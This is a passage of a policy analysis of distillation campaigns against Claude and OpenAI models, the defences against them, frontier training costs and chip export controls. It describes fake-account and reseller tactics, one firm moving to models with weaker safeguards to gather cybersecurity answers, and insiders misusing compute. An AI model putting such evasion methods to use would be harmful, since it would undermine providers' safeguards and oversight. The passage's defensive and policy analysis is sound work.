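Anthropic accused Chinese companies of covert distillation three times in 2026. It does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies gained access through resellers and thousands of fake accounts. The table lists the three disclosures separately. The June figures come from a letter to US senators, as reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The last column is a rough estimate of the output's cost at list price, assuming 2,000 output tokens per exchange at $25 per million, or five cents an exchange.

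| Disclosure | Company | Period | Exchanges | Output at assumed list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | $7,500 |
| February | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million | $170,000 |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | $650,000 |
| June | Alibaba | April to June | Nearly 29 million | $1.4 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | $7.6 million |
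| September | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | $1.2 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | $605,000 |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | $170,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | $20,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The second is five times the first, so either the campaign grew sharply in the summer or Anthropic later traced more traffic to Alibaba.

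The account numbers are harder to compare. Anthropic counted about 24,000 false accounts across the three companies in February and about 25,000 for Alibaba in June. In September it wrote that Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It also wrote that one of Alibaba's two pools of accounts held nearly 5,000. The smaller number may include only the accounts active at the peak. If so, each averaged about 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds.

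The estimated price of $7.6 million puts the largest campaign near the top of tier 3. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. A coding agent sends the teacher long files, and if each exchange included 10,000 input tokens at $5 per million, the input would cost another $7.6 million. The total could also be lower, because many exchanges may have been short and the companies probably paid less than list price. US agencies say Chinese firms saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk, and Anthropic says the resellers used stolen cards and stolen API keys.

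The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student model learned, because not every exchange produced training data directly. Zhipu allegedly used most of its traffic over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also allegedly used Claude to help build its own training systems, much as an ordinary customer might.

Good prompts are valuable too, and some companies allegedly took them from their own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. This supplied realistic tasks and earned money, but it exposed customers' secrets, including working login details for a Russian government database in one forwarded session.

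A company can also distil a model without contacting the model's provider. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. Closing accounts does not remove transcripts that are already for sale.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. In February it matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff and MiniMax's to the company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic switched to it within 24 hours. The claims are specific, and other developers report similar activity, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on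 selling them chips.

On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to copy its models' capabilities. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the campaign began at a low level on 1 July and that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, OpenAI had shut down a cluster of more than 15,000 users. It linked a core group of them to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether one actor was behind the whole campaign. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Google had earlier reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

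### The US government's claim

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger accusation. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (which Anthropic calls Zhipu). The agencies claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, and that the Chinese government is likely aware of it.

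The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that the companies find the answers useful, but it can't show that distillation matters more than everything else they do. A company might spend $7 million on a teacher model's answers and many times that on chips and engineers.

The advisory's dates are also a problem. It says DeepSeek used twelve listed teacher models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and the first R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the stated period had ended.

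DeepSeek later published updated models under the same names, and the agencies may mean those. If so, the list is weak evidence about the first R1. The agencies also complain that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. That complaint is also weaker, because the figure is for the first V3, which could not have been trained on answers from models released after it. The older OpenAI models on the list could have contributed, though. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. That is better evidence about the first versions than most of the advisory's list.

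The advisory's list of teacher models for Moonshot mixes covert access with ordinary use. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot could have run it on its own machines and trained on the output without deceiving anyone.

### What the accused say, and what nobody has measured

The companies have said little in public. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's improvements came from changes to the model's design, not from distillation, according to *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's questions about the June accusation.

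The Chinese government has responded more forcefully. Its Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Fudan memo had already made the same argument in May. It accuses US companies of a double standard, citing Alpaca and Vicuna, two early models that American universities trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

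This defence has some merit. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, by OpenAI's account, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. Another of the memo's examples is weaker, because the American company Anysphere built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published for others to use. The defence also doesn't excuse false identities or stolen cards, and the memo doesn't address whether the companies used them.

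Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Fudan memo credits DeepSeek's progress to new ways of arranging the network that save memory and computing. Those innovations are real, but distillation could still have contributed a lot, because a company can improve its network and copy a competitor's reasoning at the same time.

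None of the disclosures measures how much capability a company gained. Measuring that would require training two copies of the same base model, one with the teacher's answers and one without, and comparing them. Only the accused companies have the models and data to do this. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard for outsiders to measure and probably varies with the skill being copied and the company copying it.

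Some indirect evidence comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters article that The Business Times carried in November. It reported that Z.AI had missed its target date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter said this was partly because of better safeguards against distillation. If that is true, distillation mattered to Z.AI's schedule, but a single anonymous source can't settle how much. The same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters.

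Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, reconciles these accounts in a reasonable way. He expects anti-distillation measures to affect mainly post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for specific tasks, and so to slow the smaller releases between flagships. A flagship needs a large new pretraining run, which depends on chips. On this view, distillation can help a company improve a base model but can't replace the pretraining that produces one.

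### Companies with base models, and groups without

Everyone accused so far is a company or works for one. Most of these companies had trained large models before the alleged campaigns, and they employ people who know how to filter data, run training and tell whether a model has improved. A criminal group has no such models or staff, so it could copy the method only by starting from someone else's open-weight model and hiring specialists.

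Training would cost far less than the answers or the engineers' salaries. A tier 3 group that collected a million exchanges of 2,000 output tokens each would pay $50,000 for them, at five cents an exchange. Training needs about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through this data with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 4 × 10^20 operations. One H100 performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in about 270 hours, for around $800. Two engineers, each earning $150,000 a year, would cost $150,000 for six months' work, three times as much as the answers and nearly 200 times as much as the training.

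The group would get a modest open model with one or two improved skills. A larger open model may already have those skills, so the group would usually do better to download that instead. Distillation is more likely to help criminals indirectly, when a company distils a frontier model and publishes the student model's weights. Criminals can then use the student model without paying for the frontier model's answers or for engineers.

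Skills are harder to copy when the teacher model refuses to demonstrate them. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Claude Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It says Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. So refusals and classifiers built to stop misuse can also protect a capability from distillation, as long as no equally good teacher has weaker safeguards. A criminal group would face the same obstacle with less skill and fewer accounts.

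### Defences, and what they cost everyone else

A provider's first defence is to detect the traffic. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for a careful data analysis from hundreds of accounts look suspicious, even if each request looks harmless alone. The September advisory, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), tells providers to look for accounts that never go idle, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together. Anthropic says Alibaba still moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts soon after losing the first.

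Providers can make accounts harder to replace by checking identities. Anthropic now requires some users to verify who they are when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve. These checks inconvenience honest customers and strongly deter some, such as dissidents with good reasons not to hand over a passport.

Another defence is to make each answer less useful for training a student model. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic has limited how far new API customers can alter earlier parts of a conversation, because distillers used such changes to get at the hidden reasoning. These measures also affect honest users. A programmer trying to find out why the model made a mistake sees less of its reasoning, a researcher who studies how models reason has less to study, and software that trims or rewrites old messages for legitimate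 reasons may stop working properly.

The US agencies also suggest changing the answers. A provider can vary the model's style, shorten its reasoning, or switch suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. It can also add random noise to the model's output, a method called differential privacy, but enough noise to hinder a distiller can make the answers less accurate for everyone.

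Secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers is risky because detectors make mistakes. Suppose that 5,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of honest customers. It would flag 4,750 distillers and 9,950 honest customers. About two thirds of the people getting worse answers would be honest customers, and they couldn't appeal because nobody would have told them. Someone might rely on a bad answer about a medicine or a contract. Openly blocking suspected accounts does less hidden damage, but it also alerts the distillers.

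Altered answers can also mislead safety testers, because they often use programs to send thousands of similar prompts, which looks like distillation. If a provider gave them a weaker model without telling them, they would underestimate what the real one can do. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. But a provider can only tell the testers it knows about, so an independent academic with an ordinary account could still be misled.

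Detection and altered answers reinforce each other. Let c be the price of an exchange, A the cost of setting up an account, n the number of exchanges before the provider closes it, and u the share of answers worth keeping. Then:

cost per usable answer = (c + A/n) / u

In an invented example, an exchange costs five cents, an account costs $20 and lasts for 1,000 exchanges, and every answer is usable. Each usable answer then costs seven cents. If the provider closes accounts after 100 exchanges, the cost rises to 25 cents. If the provider also makes three quarters of the answers useless, the cost rises to $1. The distiller must also pay for a person or another model to identify the useless answers.

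At those prices, a million usable answers would cost $1 million instead of $70,000, which would deter most small groups. Collecting 151 million would cost $151 million instead of about $11 million. A large company might still pay that, since the Fudan memo puts a single frontier training run in the United States at billions of dollars or more. It would have less reason to pay if it needed only a small part of the data, or if the answers taught it less than its own research.

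Providers can also share what they find. A distiller who spreads requests across several companies and cloud services may look ordinary to each of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum by early April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that the Fudan memo cites. Sharing helps most if the companies then strengthen the service with the weakest safeguards, since Zhipu's staff went where the safeguards were worse. But records that identify a distiller's network can also describe honest customers who use the same reseller, so sharing them reduces those customers' privacy.

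Just Security argues that none of this will deter the companies, because they expect large benefits and almost no punishment. It proposes trade restrictions first and full financial sanctions if the campaigns continue. In April the White House had promised to explore ways of holding foreign distillers accountable, but Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten anyone. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. Zhipu had been on that list since January 2025 for other reasons. It still allegedly collected Claude's reasoning in June 2026, so a listing alone may not change much.

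## Training a model from scratch, from millions to $100 billion

A distiller needs a base model to improve, and somebody has to train that model from scratch. An actor who trains their own doesn't depend on another developer's answers or weights, but has to pay the full cost. That ranges from a few million dollars for the final training run of a modest model to tens of billions a year for a programme that keeps up with the leading developers.

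### Two formulas

For each token a model reads in training, the computer does about two operations per parameter to predict the next token, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Therefore:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, the formula includes only the active parameters, those that process a given token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of 18.

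The cost follows from the speed and price of the chips:

cost = (training FLOP / useful FLOP per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour

The word "useful" is there because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision most developers train with. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that developers get 15% to 35% of that rate from the similar H800 in the main part of training and pay $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The examples below use $2 per chip-hour.

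### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company reported 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the widely quoted figure for the model.

DeepSeek's reported figure is believable for what it covers. Dividing the operations by the hours gives 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, about a third of its maximum. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) did a similar check with its own formulas and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours. Such checks show that the reported hours fit the reported model, but not what else DeepSeek spent.

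DeepSeek spent a good deal more than that. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that DeepSeek itself said the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, failed runs, data collection (including any answers taken from other companies' models) and the purchase of the chips. At the $300,000 per eight-chip server assumed earlier, the 2,048 chips used for the run would cost about $77 million. Analysts at SemiAnalysis believe DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of that generation, which it shared with the hedge fund High-Flyer and used for trading as well as AI. If they are right, the run used about 4% of those chips.

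The table uses the same $2 an hour for other open models. The chip-hours for Llama 3.1 come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) and the rest from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). The chips differ somewhat in speed, so the comparison is rough.

| Model | Starting point | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-SEA-LION-9B | Existing model | 1,350 | $2,700 |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | Existing model | 76,160 | $152,000 |
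| gpt-oss-120b | From scratch | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | From scratch | 2.788 million | $5.6 million |
| Apertus-70B | From scratch | About 6 million | $12 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | From scratch | 30.84 million | $62 million |

The SEA-LION models are existing American models with further training on Southeast Asian languages. Adapting the larger one cost about a fortieth as much as DeepSeek's final training run. Most actors who want to add knowledge of a subject to a model would do better to pay for further training than to train one from scratch. Llama 3.1 took eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3, yet *Rethinking LLM Advancement* judges it no better, so engineering skill can be worth tens of millions of dollars even at this modest scale.

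### A run 150 times larger

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Leading developers now rarely publish such figures, so there may have been larger runs since.

If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, the run needs about 350 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs roughly $700 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in about 145 days.

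That speed is optimistic. With Denain and Wu's ranges for H800s, the same run would cost from $600 million to $2.8 billion. Reinforcement learning also raises the cost, because the chips spend most of their time generating the model's attempts at tasks, which they do less efficiently. If half of the operations were reinforcement learning at 10^14 useful operations a second, the cost would rise from $700 million to $1.7 billion.

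*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated the cost of past training runs both from public cloud prices and from what developers pay for their own hardware. The estimates from cloud prices were about twice as high on average, so a newcomer who has to rent at the public price would pay more than a developer that owns its hardware.

### The rest of the programme

Final training runs take up a small share of what developers spend on computing for research. Denain and Wu put it at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on such computing. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs were about 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, each over a year. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies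 never released.

If those shares applied elsewhere, a $700 million run would belong to a programme that spends $3 billion to $7 billion on computing. DeepSeek's $5.6 million would imply computing spending of $25 million to $58 million. These are loose estimates based on three companies. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, the company's share falls to about 12%.

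A latecomer should need fewer experiments, because it can read published research and see which products succeeded. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found it in MiniMax but not in Z.ai. A latecomer can also save money through distillation. It still has to experiment, because methods that work on a small model can fail on a large one. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, makes this point in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, calling experiments essential before a long and costly run.

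Experiments matter most to an actor who can afford only one large run. If each run costs $700 million and has an even chance of producing a useful model, the runs alone would cost $1.4 billion on average, by the first section's formula for expected cost. That is beyond tier 4. Spending $200 million on experiments that raise the chance to 90% would lower the expected total to about $980 million.

Staff are the other large expense. Using reports of Anthropic's finances, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, leaving $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else. A small programme with a hundred engineers, at an assumed $300,000 each a year, would spend $30 million a year on salaries, over five times the price of DeepSeek's final run.

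### What $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion buy

An actor who doesn't want to rent computing power has to build a data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical American data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Together, these costs average about $8.5 billion a year over the life of the equipment. The chips age quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that having to replace them after three years would raise the annual cost to about $13 billion.

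The table compares three budgets with Grok 4's training run and with Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It assumes that a fifth of the money is spent on the final run, a share near the top of the range above. The data-centre column shows how large a data centre the whole budget would build instead, assuming that cost rises in proportion to size.

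| Budget | Final run | Size compared with Grok 4's | Data-centre capacity | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.3 times | 26 megawatts | 9 days |
| $10 billion | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 3 times | 260 megawatts | 3 months |
| $100 billion | 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP | 29 times | 2.6 gigawatts | 2.5 years |

With $100 billion, an actor could build two one-gigawatt data centres and run them for two years, leaving about $20 billion for staff, data and mistakes. A few years ago, that budget would have been far larger than anyone else's, but OpenAI now expects to spend $121 billion on computing for research in 2028 alone, according to OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic's Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* puts Anthropic's deals at more than five times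 the tier 5 limit, although such contracts normally run for years and much of the capacity will presumably serve customers.

The companies that own most of the data centres spend even more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on capital investments in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. A hostile programme with $100 billion would be a serious competitor, but it would be bidding against these companies for the same chips.

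### Who would choose this route

A tier 4 actor, with $10 million to $1 billion, can train a capable model. But MiniMax and Z.ai have spent similar sums, with experienced staff, and released many of the resulting models for anyone to download. In June, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months, with a Z.ai model leading the open ones. A newcomer who takes a year to hire a team and train a first model would probably end up with a weaker model than those available for free.

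Training from scratch still lets an actor choose the training data, so nobody else has filtered out dangerous material, and it removes the worry that a stranger has hidden something in the weights. But an actor can also add missing material to an existing model through further training, which cost $152,000 for a 70-billion-parameter model. For a group that wants to do harm soon, training from scratch in tier 4 is close to the worst use of the money.

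Tier 5 is different because $10 billion or more could in principle produce a kind of model that nobody publishes. Only states and the largest companies can commit such sums. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that single sites could cost as much as $200 billion within a few years. A study of 500 big computing systems found that most belong to companies, so a state without a strong AI industry would have to build one or get control of somebody else's.

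### Taking over a programme that already exists

Everything so far assumes that the actor pays, but a senior employee who misuses a developer's systems, or a government that takes control of the developer, gets a programme that others have already paid for. There is little public evidence about either case, so this argument is based mainly on what such actors could do.

An insider can gain a lot from a small share of a developer's computing power. One per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster is 1,000 chips, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about four months. Most research computing goes on experiments, many of which fail, so one more unexplained job might not attract attention. The insider may not need to train anything, since staff can often use models before release and with fewer safeguards than customers. The main obstacle is getting large jobs approved. Colleagues may also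 ask what the jobs are for, and the systems keep records.

Developers can make this harder by requiring two people to approve any large training run or any change to a model's safeguards, keeping logs that administrators can't alter, and monitoring their own staff's use of models as closely as their customers'. These measures slow research. They also work much less well if the insider is the chief executive, or if several senior people act together, because those people would normally enforce them.

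A government has more power over the company and gains more from a takeover: the chips, the unreleased models and the authority to remove safeguards. It might use emergency laws, buy the company or threaten its managers. The direct cost could be small compared with the tens of billions of dollars already invested. But researchers could resign or work badly, and foreign suppliers could stop selling. A leading developer's chips may also be in several countries, some of which could switch them off. If these things happened, finished models would still be useful, but the government would gradually lose the ability to train better ones.

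Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the largest investors in computing usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. If so, whoever seizes a leading programme could have a capability before anyone else has had time to prepare. Courts, legislatures and independent inspectors are the main protection against a government doing this, and a company can do little if they fail.

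### Chips, power, people and time

Most well-funded programmes run short of chips before they run short of money. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and money never was. In September 2026 The Information reported that G42, an AI company from wealthy Abu Dhabi, was considering American ownership to protect its access to chips. DeepSeek was planning a large order from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, but component shortages could delay delivery.

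The main shortage is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own 2028 supply of usable memory, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese chips also have less reliable software. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, and to face higher costs when they can't.

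Even so, enough inferior chips can train a strong model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. If its chips worked as efficiently as assumed above, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about six months. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times the computing power and in theory would need less than two weeks. A state limited to its own chips may therefore be able to train a model as capable as last year's best, but it can run far fewer experiments than its rivals.

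The next bottleneck is getting enough power to one place. The electricity itself is fairly cheap. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a gigawatt data centre uses about $590 million of it a year, roughly 7% of the annual cost. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would be about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. By the same figures, the 2.6 gigawatts of data centres that $100 billion would build would need about 2% of Japan's capacity or 8% of Britain's. A government could find that much if it gave the project priority, but a private group would have to persuade a grid operator to supply it.

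An actor with chips and power also needs people who can use them. DeepSeek's engineers made V3's training efficient with techniques that, according to Interconnects, only three to five other laboratories in the world had implemented well. Without such expertise, scale alone can fall short. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any other model at the time, but was not clearly better than smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method. People with these skills are hard to hire in secret because there are few of them and their colleagues notice when they leave.

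A programme that has everything else it needs is still limited by time. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a project that took two years from planning to finished model would face competitors using 25 times as much as when it began. Staying ahead therefore requires continually buying more computing power, though an actor who needs only one particular capability can stop on reaching it.

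### What outsiders can see

A large programme is hard to hide because a data centre needs land, cooling equipment and a large power connection. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, according to its *Methodology*. It estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images and the cooling equipment on the site. Epoch AI is a research institute working from public information, so an intelligence agency could presumably do better.

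The coverage has gaps, and a large data centre can stand for some time before anyone lists it. Epoch AI's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's. Images also show little about what the computers inside are doing, so a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains a model to help design weapons.

Smaller programmes can run in buildings that look ordinary. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need only about four megawatts. An actor who rents computing doesn't own a building, so the cloud company may be the only outsider able to notice. Governments can therefore detect most of tier 5 by its size but little of tier 4, where they have to rely on records of chip sales and rentals.

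### Export controls and smuggling

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. These controls have clearly made large programmes harder. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. Epoch AI's separate work on memory supports a similar conclusion.

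Hardware controls have done less to stop developers from training good models at a smaller scale. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules of the time. The H800 matched the H100 in computing power but had slower connections between chips, which DeepSeek's engineers worked around. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from this that hardware controls can't completely stop the countries they target from building models near the frontier.

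Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site. The range is wide, which reflects how little outsiders know about the trade. Smuggled chips may have made up a third of the country's computing capacity. Even the low figure would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about 50 days if all the chips were in one well-run cluster, though they almost certainly aren't.

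Enforcement has been slow. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the authorities have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, the same month investigators inspected it. The statement announcing the criminal investigation into Megaspeed included no charges. By December 2026 prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

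Export controls still matter even though many chips are smuggled past them, because a smuggled chip costs more, comes without the maker's support and may be hard to replace. A state can cope with these problems. A criminal group in a country without restrictions doesn't face them, because it can buy or rent the same chips legally.

### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often rent one in another country. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. Those countries include China, Russia,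 Iran and North Korea. The rule can also apply to chips already in use if the data centre takes on such a customer.

The rule's limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed and precision. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. Renting that many for a year would cost about $13 million at $2 per chip per hour. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, but would need more than 50 years to repeat Grok 4's. The rule therefore seriously hinders a frontier programme but barely affects a tier 3 actor.

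The rule depends on suppliers knowing their customers, so they must ask whether a foreign data centre serves restricted companies. If the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The check covers indirect ownership and customers who train models on a restricted company's behalf. Knowledge includes being aware that a prohibited use is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, so a supplier can't safely avoid asking.

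It is too early to say how well the rule works, because it took effect on 19 November and data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Earlier private checks give little reason for confidence. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in November Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from companies outside China, which leaves up to 49% for Chinese customers. It also reports that restricted Nvidia chips had turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

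The new rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department thinks chips are likely to be diverted. American companies there are exempt if they report regularly. Malaysia has separately said that its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Records like these could help investigators compare the chips a country has bought with those running there.

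All of these checks concern nationality. A company from an unrestricted country can rent 10,000 chips without triggering the licence requirement, whatever it plans to do with them. To catch a hostile customer, a cloud provider would have to ask about purpose as well as ownership, and watch for signs that the answer was false. Honest customers would object to some of this scrutiny, since a provider that can inspect a training run could also learn trade secrets.

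### Reporting thresholds

Some governments have tried to identify dangerous programmes by the size of their training runs. The EU presumes a systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, a run that costs about $14 million at the speed and price used here. The revoked American executive order set its level at 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $140 million. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best open models of its time, but its final training run used a third of the compute at the EU threshold.

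In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that set the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a month before the release of Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have exceeded it. Epoch AI projected from the trend at the time that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. An agency could study 30 models closely, but a list of 200 would include many that were no longer remarkable. Raising the threshold shortens the list, but training also becomes more efficient every year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls further below the threshold.

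A malicious developer has no reason to report honestly. Thresholds mainly affect law-abiding companies, where they let a regulator ask about safety tests and protection against theft. To find malicious developers, a government would need reports from companies that sell or rent out chips, which see large orders whether or not the customer admits to training a model.

### Narrow models

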